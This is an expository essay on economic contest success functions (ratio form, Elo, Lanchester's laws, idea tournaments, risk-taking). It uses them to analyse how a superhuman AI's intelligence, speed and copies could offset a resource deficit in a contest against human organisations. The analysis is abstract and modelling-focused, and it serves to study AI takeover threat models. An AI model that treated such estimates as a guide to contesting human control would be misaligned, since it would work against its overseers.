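# Where intelligence enters a contest success function: effort multiplier, noise reduction or decisiveness

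## What a contest success function measures, and what it leaves out

In economics, a contest is any situation in which rivals spend effort, money or other resources to raise their chance of winning a prize that they cannot all have. Examples include wars, lawsuits, election campaigns, patent races and football matches. In a model of a contest, the contest success function is the rule that converts the rivals' efforts into each side's probability of winning. Levine and Mattozzi (2021), in *Success in contests*, give it the same standing in the theory of contests that the production function has in the theory of the firm. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, draw the same comparison but note two differences: a contest function yields a probability rather than a quantity of goods, and its inputs work against each other rather than together.

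The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the most popular contest success function in 1980. According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), he thought his model resembled a court trial or any other conflict between two parties. That breadth makes contest success functions attractive for estimating how a superhuman AI would fare against opponents with far more people, money and hardware. The standard functions take effort as an input but not intelligence, so the modeler has to decide where intelligence enters, and the same facts can give very different answers depending on that decision.

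### The ratio form

Call the two sides A and B, and let A always be the more intelligent one. Write ρ (rho) for the resource ratio, A's resources divided by B's. The odds of A winning are the probability that A wins divided by the probability that A loses, so odds of 1 mean a 50 percent chance. The ratio form, or Tullock form, is then one line:

odds of A winning = ρ^r

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, wrote it this way. Textbooks more often print the equivalent formula for the probability itself, which is A's resources to the power r, divided by the sum of both sides' resources to the power r. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. It is the same number for both sides, and the higher it is, the more surely the side with more resources wins. (The letter varies. Hirshleifer writes m, Jia and colleagues write μ.)

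| r | A's chance with half of B's resources (ρ = 0.5) | A's odds with a tenth (ρ = 0.1) | A's chance with a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 0.32 | 24% |
| 1 | 33% | 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| infinity | 0% | 0 | 0% |

At r = 0 resources have no effect and the contest is a coin toss. At r = 1 each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total resources, as in a raffle where each unit buys one ticket. At r = 2 a side with twice the other's resources has four-to-one odds of winning. In the limit as r goes to infinity, the side with more resources always wins, however small its lead, and economists study this case as the all-pay auction. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls a contest with r above 1 "rich-rewarding" and one with r below 1 "poor-rewarding". In a poor-rewarding contest the poorer side still loses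 more often than not, but its chance of winning is greater than its share of the resources.

The right-hand columns show the running example, in which side A has one tenth of side B's resources. With r = 1 and no advantage in intelligence, A wins 9.1 percent of the time, or one time in eleven. Any claim about what intelligence can do for A is a claim about how much it changes that probability, and through what mechanism.

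The ratio form makes some assumptions that hold for any choice of r. Only the ratio of resources matters, so 10 units against 100 gives the same odds as 10 million against 100 million. In Hirshleifer's alternative, the difference form, success depends on the gap in resources. With the steepness from his numerical examples (0.04 per unit), 10 units against 100 give A a 2.7 percent chance. Doubling both sides' resources doubles the gap and lowers A's chance to less than a tenth of one percent. The two forms also differ when one side commits nothing. Under the ratio form that side loses everything to an opponent who commits anything at all, whereas under the difference form it keeps some chance. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit clashes under close to ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield and full information, and the difference form to suit fights with refuges, poor information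 and tired victors.

*Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* points out another, less obvious assumption of the whole Tullock family, that extra effort by the leading side always reduces what the trailing side gains from a little more effort of its own. If r = 1 and A puts in 10 units of effort against B's 100, one more unit raises A's chance of winning by about 0.8 percentage points. If B goes up to 200, the same extra unit adds less than 0.5 points. This assumption may well be right for many conflicts. It would be wrong where the leader's activity makes the follower's own effort more productive, as when a rival can copy published research, and changing r cannot correct the error.

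The form also cannot represent a stalemate, since the two sides' probabilities of winning add up to one. Jia and colleagues describe a variant that adds a constant to the denominator, and the constant acts like a third party whose victory is a draw.

### Effort times luck

The formula follows from a simple model of a contest in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by luck, and the higher performance wins. This is one good reason to treat it as more than a convenient curve. Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, worked out which kind of luck gives exactly the ratio form. The derivation is short and shows what r stands for.

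Effective effort means what a side brings to the contest after skill and allocation have done their work and before luck strikes. With no advantage in intelligence it is simply resources. Write e for a side's effective effort and θ (theta) for its luck, so that performance is e × θ. Jia's luck follows the inverse exponential distribution, which has two parameters, α and r:

probability that luck is below z = exp(−α z^(−r))

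Performance is below some level y exactly when luck is below y/e. Putting y/e in place of z gives

probability that performance is below y = exp(−α e^r y^(−r))

Effort multiplies α by e^r without changing the shape of the distribution. Call the product w, so that A has weight w_A = α e_A^r and B has weight w_B = α e_B^r. Suppose A's performance exceeds a fraction u of A's possible performances. From the formula, the probability that B falls short of A's performance is u^(w_B/w_A). Because u is A's own percentile, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so A's chance of winning is the average of u^(w_B/w_A) over that range, which is w_A/(w_A + w_B). A's odds of winning are therefore w_A/w_B. The common α cancels, leaving (e_A/e_B)^r, which equals ρ^r when effort equals resources.

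The parameter α scales a side's performance and drops out when both sides have the same α. If they differ, the odds pick up a constant factor in favour of one side, which is where skill weights on effort come from. Both sides share the parameter r, which describes how widely luck varies. At r = 1, a lucky draw at the 75th percentile is 4.8 times as large as an unlucky one at the 25th. At r = 2 it is 2.2 times as large, and at r = 10 only about 1.2 times. In the running case, A wins only if its luck is more than ten times B's, which happens once in eleven contests at r = 1 and once in 101 at r = 2. Less luck means a higher r only because the luck that could make up for a deficit in effort gets smaller while the deficit stays the same size.

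Noise, measured on a logarithmic scale, is exactly inversely proportional to decisiveness, r. If the noise σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the logarithm of a side's luck, then σ = 1.28/r, so halving the noise on both sides doubles the decisiveness. Jia and colleagues report that the 2008 derivation interprets the exponent r itself as the "noise" of the contest, although a large exponent means little noise.

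*A Micro Foundation of Generalized Multi-Prize Lottery Contests* (Fu and Lu, 2008) derives the ratio form by adding random noise to the logarithm of output, and it offers an appealing explanation for the noise's odd distribution. The noise follows an extreme-value distribution, which describes the largest of many random draws. The paper concludes that a ratio-form contest is, in effect, one in which the judge counts each contestant's best attempt. A research race is the clearest example. Suppose A runs 10 experiments and B runs 100, each experiment is equally likely to turn out the best of all 110, and the best idea takes the patent. A wins with probability 10/110, or 9.1 percent, as in the running case.

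Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found the same arithmetic experimentally. He trained about 200 agents to play Hex, a board game about connecting opposite edges, with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns by playing against itself. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the games. Jones noticed that a toy model, which he credits to Paul Christiano, gives the same figure. In that model, each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the player with the highest number wins. Jones said the match might be a coincidence, and that caution seems right given that he tested only one game.

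The derivation supports the ratio form less firmly than it may appear to. Jia and colleagues note that the inverse exponential is the only distribution of luck that produces the ratio form when there are more than two contestants. With two, other distributions also produce it, and an earlier derivation obtained the r = 1 case from ordinary exponential luck. The distribution of each side's luck therefore can't be inferred from a record of duels that fits the ratio form, which is a problem for anyone who wants to say that intelligence changes that distribution. Luck also need not produce the ratio form at all. If the logarithm of luck is normally distributed, the winning chances follow a slightly different curve with thinner tails. Suppose both curves are fitted so that a side with half the resources wins a third of the time. For a side with a tenth of the resources, they still roughly agree,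 with the ratio form giving 9.1 percent and the normal version 7.6 percent. For a side with a hundredth, they give 1.0 percent and 0.2 percent. Estimates for very lopsided contests, which people usually have in mind when they talk about superintelligence, therefore depend on a part of the curve that evenly matched contests do little to constrain.

### Logarithms and Elo ratings

Take logarithms of both sides of the ratio form and it becomes a straight line:

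log(odds) = r × log(ρ) = r × (log of A's resources − log of B's resources)

Converting the odds back into a probability gives the logistic curve, which is S-shaped, runs from 0 to 1 and passes through 50 percent where the two sides are equal. Hirshleifer's difference form is also a logistic curve, but its horizontal axis shows resources, while the ratio form's shows the logarithm of resources.

Chess players have used this curve for decades in the Elo rating system, which gives each player a number. The gap between two players' numbers predicts the result, and a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds. Neumann and Gros (2022) explain the connection in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two strengths gives the odds. (Draws count as half a win, so strictly the formula predicts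 the expected score.) If ratings rise by a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in some resource, then strength is a power of that resource. The exponent, which is r in the contest success function, is that number of points divided by 400. In the running case, the deficit is 400 Elo points if r = 1 and 800 if r = 2.

This makes r measurable, at least in games. Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game of lining up five pieces on a board whose quadrants rotate, and found an exponent of 0.55 for training compute in both. Jones's ratings in Hex rise by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute, an exponent of 1.25. On the fitted lines, a side with a tenth of its opponent's compute wins 22 percent of the time in Connect Four and Pentago and 5 percent in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the gap, but suggest that it may come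 from the type of game or the design of the networks. A model therefore can't treat r as a universal constant, and r = 1 is only a convenient default.

The straight line holds only over a limited range. In Neumann and Gros's experiments, ratings stopped rising as agents approached perfect play, and in Jones's they stayed flat until an agent had enough compute to do better than random moves. Any rating on a single scale also assumes that strength is transitive. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where that assumption fails and Elo ratings carry no information. The ratio form with one kind of resource makes the same assumption, so it poorly describes a side that wins by finding the one strategy its opponent cannot answer.

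### Why intelligence has no given place

"Effort" in these formulas is almost never a raw quantity. Jia and colleagues say that efforts are themselves outputs of production functions, which have many inputs and may differ between the two sides. In a war, effort is military capacity on the battlefield, produced from labour and from arms that other labour and materials produced. In sport, it includes the coaches' work. Jia and colleagues keep the production functions in the background because their subject is how efforts turn into chances of winning. Similarly, Hirshleifer noted in a parenthesis that one could adjust each side's input by an "effectiveness coefficient", but he left it out as a straightforward generalization. That was fine for the questions he was asking, but in a contest between unequal minds, the coefficient contains most of what matters.

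Two recent papers on AI treat capability in opposite ways. *Performance Manipulation* (2026), a model of competition for jobs and grants, includes AI capability explicitly in the production function. Contestants divide their effort between creative and mechanical work, and better AI makes the mechanical work more productive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states racing to build superintelligence. It combines computing power, research progress and GDP into a single "capability gap", divides the gap by a noise term that both states share, and feeds the result into a logistic curve. If the gap is the logarithm of a ratio, this is the ratio form again, with r equal to one over the noise term. Combining the inputs is reasonable for finding out when a state would prefer to pause, but it makes better researchers and a bigger economy interchangeable.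 The noise term is also supposed to capture doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but it can't fully do so, because one state still wins however large the noise, with each state's chance approaching 50 percent.

Contest theory does not settle which of these choices is right, but a modeller can define intelligence in advance. Here it has to mean whatever changes a side's chances when both sides' resources stay fixed. This definition covers planning, learning, persuasion and avoiding blunders equally well, and intelligence in this sense need not resemble human cleverness.

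Defined that way, intelligence is a residual, so it depends on what the modeller has already counted. If the list of resources omits high ground or a friendly judge, their effects will be counted as intelligence. Compute is harder to classify. In Jones's experiments on the largest Hex board, an agent with ten times the training compute needed only about one fifteenth as much compute during play to perform as well. The better-trained agent is more intelligent if the modeller counts only compute during play, but counting training compute too reclassifies some or all of that intelligence as a resource. Either method is defensible, but an argument that switches between them partway through will count the same advantage twice.

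With the resources listed and fixed, there are four places where intelligence can enter:

1. It can multiply effort, so that one unit of A's resources does the work of m units of B's.
2. It can reduce A's own noise, so that A performs close to its usual level every time while B's performance goes on varying as before.
3. It can raise r for both sides, so that luck decides less and the side with more effective effort wins more reliably, whichever side that is.
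4. It can improve the allocation of inputs, so that A gets more effective effort out of the same total by dividing it better among its uses.

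## Intelligence as a multiplier on effort

The simplest way to put intelligence into the ratio form is to let it stretch resources. If one unit of side A's effort does the work of m units of B's, then A's effective effort is m times its resources, and

odds of A winning = (mρ)^r

The number m is the effort multiplier. A has an even chance when mρ = 1, so the break-even ratio, meaning the resource ratio at which the more intelligent side wins half the time, is 1/m. A side with m = 10 therefore breaks even with a tenth of its opponent's resources, however much luck matters. The break-even ratio does not depend on decisiveness, r, which only sets how fast a side's chances rise or fall away from that point. In the running case, where A has one tenth of B's resources, A's chances are as follows.

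| m | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 76% | 91% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

On this model, if A has any resources at all, enough intelligence can give it any chance of winning short of certainty. For A to win the running case 99 percent of the time, m has to be about 990 if r = 1, about 100 if r = 2, and about 98,000 if r = 0.5. If A has no resources, ρ is zero and no multiplier helps. This exception may matter less than it seems to, because whether ρ is zero depends on what the modeller counts as a resource. An AI with no money still runs on somebody's hardware, so its ρ is zero only if the modeller doesn't count hardware.

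The same arithmetic means that B can cancel A's advantage in intelligence if it multiplies its own resources by m. The view that no amount of human money, labour and hardware could make a difference against a superintelligence therefore requires either an infinite m or a different model.

In logarithms, the multiplier is a constant added to the resource term:

log(odds) = r × (log m + log ρ)

The S-shaped curve keeps its shape and shifts sideways by log m. In Elo points the advantage is 400 × r × log10(m), so with r = 1 a multiplier of 10 is worth 400 points whether A has a thousandth of B's resources or ten times as much. This makes the strong assumption that the exchange rate between intelligence and resources is the same in contests of every size and imbalance, whereas a brilliant engineer might be worth ten ordinary ones in designing a bridge but only one labourer in pouring the concrete.

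### Inside or outside the exponent

The easiest mistake to make with this model is to put the multiplier in the wrong place. Many contest models do give one side an advantage by means of a coefficient, but they write it like this:

odds of A winning = aρ^r

Riis and Clark (1997), in *Contest success functions*, showed that this weighted form follows from two conditions. The first is Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two contestants do not depend on who else is competing. The second is that multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves everyone's chances alone. Neither condition requires the contest to treat the contestants equally, which is why each can have a weight of its own. They do have to share the exponent. If A's effort carried a higher exponent than B's, doubling both efforts would move the odds in A's favour and break the second condition. (The proof needs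 at least three contestants. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, credits Pavlo Blavatskyy with a counterexample for two, so in a duel the weighted form is one option among several.)

The coefficient a looks like m but sits outside the exponent, where r does not act on it. In the running case with r = 2, m = 10 makes the odds (10 × 0.1)² = 1, so A wins half the time. With a = 10 instead, the odds are 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 and A wins 9 percent of the time. A needs a = 100 for an even chance. With r = 0.5 the difference is reversed, and a = 10 gives A a 76 percent chance while m = 10 gives 50 percent.

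The two coefficients are related by a = m^r, so at r = 1 they are equal and the mistake has no consequences. It matters when a modeller who started from r = 1 tries other values to see whether the conclusion holds. Suppose the coefficient is 100 and r rises from 1 to 2 and then to 3. With the coefficient inside the bracket raised to the power r, A's chance goes from 91 percent to 99 and then to 99.9. With the coefficient outside, it goes from 91 percent to 50 and then to 9. Two modellers who differed only in which side of the bracket they put the coefficient would therefore reach opposite conclusions, one that decisive contests favour the AI and the other that they favour its opponents.

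Measuring a and m takes different experiments. Jia and colleagues point out that when both sides put in the same effort, the first side's chance of winning in the weighted form is its own weight divided by the sum of the weights. So a is A's odds of winning on equal resources. To find m, an experimenter would cut A's resources until the contest is even, when the ratio of A's resources to B's is 1/m. Suppose an AI and a team of experts get the same amount of time, and the AI wins ten contests for every one it loses. Then a = 10, but the multiplier could be about 3.2 (if r = 2) or 100 (if r = 0.5). The AI could fairly be described as "ten times better than the experts" on this result, but that figure is a poor guide to how many experts it would take to match the AI.

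Sometimes the multiplier belongs outside the production function. In Fu and Lu's model, a contestant's performance is luck multiplied by the output of a production function, which can have diminishing returns. Suppose output grows with the square root of spending, so that r = 0.5. An AI that makes every dollar go as far as ten dollars used to has m = 10, and its output rises by a factor of only 3.2. An AI that gets ten times the output from any given spending has a = 10, which is equivalent to m = 100. Either could be reported as a tenfold gain in productivity, so a modeller has to find out whether the ten applies to spending or to output.

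### Lanchester's laws

The same problem arises in military theory. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester developed two models of how armies wear each other down. The quality of A's soldiers, q, is the rate at which one of them kills divided by the rate at which one of B's soldiers does.

Under Lanchester's linear law, soldiers fight one against one, and those without an opponent wait. B then loses q soldiers on average for each one A loses, so A outlasts B if q is greater than the ratio of B's soldiers to A's, that is, if qρ > 1.

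Under the square law, everybody can shoot at once. B's losses per minute are proportional to the number of A's soldiers still standing, and A's losses to the number of B's. With A and B now standing for those numbers, the two equations together imply that

qA² − B²

stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, B runs out of soldiers first, so A wins if qρ² > 1.

If A has 10 soldiers and B has 100, A's soldiers need to be 10 times as good as B's for A to break even under the linear law, and 100 times as good under the square law. In a square-law battle with q = 10, the constant is 10 × 10² − 100², or −9,000, so B finishes with the square root of 9,000 soldiers, which is about 95. A loses all 10 soldiers and kills about five of B's.

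A large army has two advantages under the square law: it fires more shots and takes longer to destroy. A soldier who shoots ten times as fast matches ten ordinary soldiers only in the first respect. If that soldier can also survive ten times as many hits, q becomes 100, because B's soldiers now kill at a tenth of their former rate. One soldier is then worth ten in both respects, which is what m = 10 means. So in the square law, quality q is a coefficient outside the exponent, and the multiplier m is its square root.

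Lanchester's equations contain no luck, so the stronger side always wins, and the 2 in the square law does not measure decisiveness. A modeller who wants probabilities would take √q × ρ as the ratio of effective efforts and raise it to a power r that suits the amount of luck in the battle. The effect of an AI that directs weapons depends on which quality it improves. Improving aim by some factor raises q by that factor, and improving evasion by the same factor as well raises q by the factor squared.

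### A tournament of ideas

Research contests give the multiplier a firmer foundation than the example of soldiers does. In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, Fullerton and McAfee (1996) study a tournament in which firms compete to innovate. Each unit of effort produces one idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea wins the prize.

This generalizes the patent race of 10 experiments against 100. Suppose A has n_A independent ideas and B has n_B, all drawn from the same distribution. Each idea is equally likely to be the best, so A's odds of winning are n_A/n_B, however rare good ideas are. If the number of ideas is proportional to resources, the odds equal the resource ratio ρ, and the tournament is a ratio-form contest with r = 1. The exponent would be lower if spending had diminishing returns in ideas, which Kirkegaard (2020), in *Microfounded Contest Design*, says is often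 the sensible assumption.

Jia and colleagues describe an extension by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe to patent races, in which the first firm to succeed wins regardless of the quality of its idea. Effort raises the rate at which a firm makes discoveries. If we ignore discounting for a later prize, a firm's chance of being first is its share of all firms' combined rate, which is the ratio form again. A team that works ten times as fast has ten times the rate, so speed is a multiplier in a race as well as in a tournament.

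Intelligence can enter the tournament in several ways and still be represented by the multiplier m. The most obvious is that A gets m ideas from the same resources that give B one. The firms in Fullerton and McAfee's model differ in the cost of a unit of effort, which is equivalent because a firm that pays a tenth as much per idea gets ten times as many from the same budget.

A's ideas may also be better rather than more numerous. Suppose that for each idea A puts forward, A thinks of k possibilities, each as good on average as one of B's ideas, judges them without error and keeps the best. Let F(x) be the probability that one of B's ideas is worse than some level x. One of A's ideas is worse than x only if all k possibilities were, which has probability F(x)^k, so all n_A of A's ideas are worse than x with probability F(x)^(k × n_A). The probability would be the same if A had k times as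 many ordinary ideas, so m = k. With k = 10, the running case is an even contest.

That equivalence lets us roughly convert quality into a multiplier. The median of the best of k draws lies at the percentile 0.5^(1/k), so k is about 69 if A's typical idea is as good as B's one-in-a-hundred idea, and about 690 if it is as good as B's one-in-a-thousand idea. An AI whose ordinary work matches the best one percent of human work in some field could therefore have an even chance of winning with about 1.4 percent as many attempts, assuming the rest of its distribution also follows the best-of-k pattern.

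It may well not follow that pattern, and then the multiplier breaks down. Kirkegaard shows that if A's ideas are more likely than its rivals' to clear any given bar, the ratio form with the plain count of ideas gives only a lower bound on A's chance. How far A's chance exceeds that bound depends on the shapes of the two distributions, and there may be no constant m that describes it.

The extreme case is an idea better than any the rival could draw. If all of A's ideas are like that, A needs only one to win for certain, however many B has. Suppose instead that each of A's ideas has a 10 percent chance of being beyond B's reach and is otherwise ordinary. With 10 ideas against 100, A has at least one unreachable idea 65 percent of the time, and its wins in the remaining cases bring its total chance to 68 percent. An effort multiplier m would have to be about 22 to produce the same chance. If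 B increases its ideas to 1,000, A's chance falls only to 65.5 percent, and m would have to rise to about 190 to match it. The apparent multiplier grows as B spends more, although nothing about A has changed.

Disagreements about superintelligence seem to depend more on whether both sides can find the same ideas than on the size of any multiplier. People who expect human numbers to matter usually assume that both sides search the same space of ideas at different speeds, while those who don't expect numbers to matter at all usually assume that one side can find ideas the other cannot.

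### Head starts

A multiplier is worth nothing to a side with no resources. A head start is a variant without that property. It adds a constant b to A's effort, so that with r = 1

odds of A winning = (b + A's resources)/(B's resources)

If A has a head start of 40 and puts in 10 units of effort against B's 100, A's odds are 50 to 100, a 33 percent chance of winning. If A puts in no effort, it still has a 29 percent chance.

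With a head start, the ratio of resources no longer determines the odds. The same head start gives A an 80 percent chance of winning when A has 1 unit and B has 10, but only 12 percent when A has 100 and B has 1,000. Yu derives a general version, in which each side's weight is b + a × (effort)^r, by relaxing Riis and Clark's second condition. Scaling up all efforts may now change the odds, and only the part of each side's influence that comes from effort has to keep its proportions. Yu also interprets the result as a two-stage contest. Effort may decide the winner in the first stage. If it doesn't, a second lottery awards the prize based on head starts alone. This second lottery happens less often as both sides exert more effort.

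In the tournament of ideas, this constant can represent ability. In *Innovation Contests with Entry Auction* (Giebe, 2010), a seller's ability is a number of free draws of ideas, interpreted as expertise or prior knowledge, and effort adds more draws. A seller with 40 free ideas who works to produce 10 more competes like one with 50. Fullerton and McAfee use almost the same tournament but model ability as a lower cost for each new idea. In Giebe's model, however, a seller who makes no effort produces no innovation, so free draws alone give no chance of winning.

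Kirkegaard objects that bonuses of this kind, whether added or multiplied, usually lack a compelling foundation. The objection concerns contests in which a designer favours one side, because a designer who cannot observe effort cannot apply a bonus to it. It is weaker when the advantage is the contestant's own, because extra draws and free draws both happen before anyone judges the results.

A side can also begin with one very good idea instead of many average ones. In Fullerton and McAfee's analysis of this case, the holder of the best starting idea wins if no new draw beats it, and otherwise its chance of winning equals its share of the new draws. Suppose A starts with an idea at the 99th percentile and makes 10 new draws against B's 100. All 110 draws fall short of the starting idea with probability 0.99^110, or 33 percent, and A's overall chance of winning is 39 percent. With an idea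 at the 99.9th percentile, it is 91 percent. As the percentile approaches 100, A's victory becomes certain, as it does when A's ideas are out of B's reach. At any lower percentile, the advantage shrinks toward zero as B makes more draws. If B makes 1,000, an idea at the 99th percentile leaves A with a 1 percent chance.

The choice between the two forms in a model of AI depends on when intelligence helps. Knowledge that a system has before the contest begins acts like a head start, and it loses value as the contest gets longer and more expensive. What the system can do with each additional hour or dollar acts like a multiplier and keeps its value at any scale. Most real systems would have some of both.

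### Counting speed and copies once

Software can run faster than a person thinks, and its owner can copy it. A model of a contest between an AI and human organisations should include both speed and copying, but a modeller can easily count each one twice, as a resource and as a kind of intelligence.

Suppose that B employs 1,000 researchers. A runs 100 copies of an AI, each of which thinks ten times as fast as a person and no better. There are two correct ways to set up the contest with r = 1:

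- Measure resources in workers. A has 100 against 1,000, so ρ = 0.1. Each of A's workers does the work of ten, so m = 10. A wins 50 percent of the time.
- Measure resources in hours of human-speed thought. A's 100 copies supply as many as B's 1,000 people, so ρ = 1. An hour of A's thought is worth the same as an hour of B's, so m = 1. A wins 50 percent of the time.

The error is to combine ρ = 1 from the second method with m = 10 from the first. This raises A's chance to 91 percent, even though no one has added any researchers. In general, counting a factor of s twice multiplies the odds by s^r, so with r = 2 the same error would give A a 99 percent chance.

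In the formula, m and ρ appear only as the product mρ, so a change of units that makes ρ ten times as large must make m ten times as small. If the product changes, the modeller has counted something twice or left something out. A multiplier therefore has no meaning without a unit. "A hundred times as productive" could mean per copy, per hour, per dollar or per chip, and the four numbers can differ enormously for the same system.

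The same mistake can occur with hardware. A given stock of chips can, roughly, run many copies slowly or fewer copies fast, so multiplying the largest possible number of copies by the highest possible speed counts the chips twice. If the resource is computing power, A uses it for both copies and speed, and m should include only what A gets from each unit beyond what B gets.

Copies also multiply effort by less than their number when they produce the same ideas. The tournament of ideas assumes independent draws. If A runs 100 copies of one model and every idea occurs to ten of them, A has only 10 distinct ideas. Against 100 independent ideas from B, A wins 9.1 percent of the time, the same as if it ran 10 copies that each produced a different idea. Copies that share notes can avoid some of this duplication, but reading the notes takes time.

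## Intelligence as fewer errors on one side

An effort multiplier treats intelligence as getting more out of each unit of resources. Intelligence is also commonly pictured as making fewer mistakes. A side that never gets tired or misreads a map performs close to its usual level, while its opponent's performance goes up and down. The ratio form can't represent this difference because both sides share the exponent r and therefore have the same amount of noise.

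A model with normally distributed luck can. Let the logarithm of each side's performance equal the logarithm of its resources plus a normal error that averages zero, and give each side its own spread, σA for A and σB for B. The side with the higher performance wins. The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, so

probability that A wins = Φ(ln ρ / √(σA² + σB²))

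ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets. If σ is 1, a side's performance stays within a factor of 2.7 of its usual level about two thirds of the time.

In the running case, ln ρ is −2.30. If both sides have a σ of 1, A wins with probability Φ(−2.30/1.41), or 5.2 percent. (This is lower than the usual 9.1 percent because a σ of 1 corresponds to an r of about 1.28.) If A becomes so intelligent that it makes no errors, the denominator falls from 1.41 to 1, and A's chance of winning falls by almost four fifths, to 1.1 percent.

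### Who gains from steadiness

With a tenth of B's resources, A loses whenever both sides perform as usual. It can win only if it performs exceptionally well or B performs exceptionally badly. In this model, A's "errors" include its unusually good performances, so an A that makes no errors can win only if B falls to a tenth of its normal level.

| ρ | A's chance, both σ = 1 | A's chance, σA = 0 | A's chance, σA = 3 |
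|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 1.1% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 24% | 41% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 69% | 76% | 59% |
| 10 | 95% | 99% | 77% |

The number in brackets has the same sign as ln ρ, which is positive when A is ahead and negative when A is behind. Less noise moves that number further from zero, so it helps the side that is ahead and hurts the side that is behind. The break-even ratio is 1 for every combination of σA and σB, so in this model reducing noise cannot turn an underdog into a favourite.

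The formula also contains only the sum of the variances, so whose noise changes doesn't matter. If B's σ rises to 3 while A's stays at 1, A's chance in the running case is again 23 percent. An underdog that can't vary its own performance can try to make its opponent's performance less predictable, as a chess engine does when it complicates a losing position.

An effort multiplier can change whether removing A's errors helps or hurts it. With m = 100 in the running case, A's effective effort is ten times B's, and removing A's errors raises its chance of winning from 95 to 99 percent. People who argue that an AI would beat a far larger opponent sometimes list its speed and its freedom from mistakes as two separate reasons. If errors are neutral, freedom from mistakes helps the AI only if its speed has already put it ahead.

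### Choosing how much to gamble

An intelligent side that is behind would look for gambles rather than choose to be steady. The table shows how much gambling might help. Raising σA from 1 to 3 more than quadruples A's chance in the running case, and a σA of 10 would bring it to 41 percent, but no σA takes it above 50 percent.

Economists have studied this choice in tournaments where contestants pick their level of risk partway through. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) analyses fund managers competing to finish the year with the highest return. With two managers and no limit on risk, the trailing manager can always raise her chance of winning to one half, whatever the leader does. If risk is limited, and returns are symmetric and cluster around a single peak, the leader takes no risk and the trailing manager takes as much as she can. Adding risk would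 sometimes let the leader beat a rival who would have overtaken her, but it would more often make her lose to one who would have finished just behind, because the rival's results are less likely the further they are from the peak.

With three or more managers, the leader cuts risk only if her lead is large enough. She has to beat the best of several rivals who are taking risks, and one of them is likely to get lucky.

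The sign rule also assumes that the two sides' luck is independent. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, found that the best choice of risk depends heavily on how closely the outcomes of the two sides' gambles are correlated. If that correlation is c, the noise in the difference has variance σA² + σB² − 2cσAσB, which a leader minimizes by setting its own σ to c times the trailer's. If the correlation is perfect, the leader is safest making the same bet as its rival, as when a leading sailor tacks whenever the boat behind does.

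Gambles usually lower the expected score, and a clever underdog has to work out how much to give up. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, uses the same formula for sports, with points in place of logarithms: a team should maximize its expected margin divided by the square root of the summed variances. A basketball team that makes half its two-point shots and 30 percent of its three-point shots loses 10 percent of its expected score by switching to threes, but its variance rises by about 90 percent. Against an opponent that makes 55 percent of its twos, Skinner finds that the team should switch when its deficit exceeds 0.39 points for each possession left, or about 8 points with 20 possessions left. If the team is 12 points behind at that stage, the formula gives it a 1.3 percent chance of winning with twos and 1.8 percent with threes, so it should switch even though it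 will probably still lose. A team with a lead should reduce variance, for example by conceding one certain point rather than an even chance of two.

By comparison, the gambles in the table involve suspiciously little sacrifice. Raising σA from 1 to 3 leaves A's median performance unchanged, but a lognormal variable's average exceeds its median by a factor of exp(σ²/2), so A's average performance becomes 55 times as high. In the running case, A's average would be more than five times B's, so A would be the underdog only in the sense that it loses more often than it wins.

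Suppose instead that A can gamble in any way it likes as long as its average performance stays at a tenth of B's. If B always performs at exactly its average level, A can win at most 10 percent of the time, because exceeding that level more often would raise A's own average. B can halve that limit by varying its performance. If B's performance is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and twice its average, A's chance of winning is at most half the ratio of the averages, or 5 percent, however A gambles. The favourite now gains from some noise of its own, because the underdog can no longer gamble on just exceeding a fixed level.

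*Distributional Competition* (2026) describes the fixed average as a natural assumption in many settings, but says it is also reasonable to let contestants choose any distribution of output at a cost. The choice matters for a model of AI because fixing the median lets an underdog that gambles approach an even chance of winning, while fixing the average keeps its chance near or below its share of the resources.

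### What leaders and trailers do

In the laboratory, people mostly follow the sign rule. Usvitskiy (2022), in *Strategic risk-taking in dynamic contests*, ran a contest over several periods in which subjects chose between riskier and safer lotteries. They tended to choose the riskier ones when behind and the safer ones when ahead, and the size of the gap didn't seem to matter, as two-player theory predicts.

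Evidence from professionals fits the model less well. Using daily data on mutual funds from 1999 to 2022, Chen and colleagues found that funds leading at midyear cut their annualized volatility by 0.42 percent relative to funds in the middle, and that those with the largest leads cut it most. But trailing funds also cut theirs, by 0.34 percent, which the model doesn't explain. They suggest that managers who are doing badly may fear losing their jobs, in which case they are not trying only to win.

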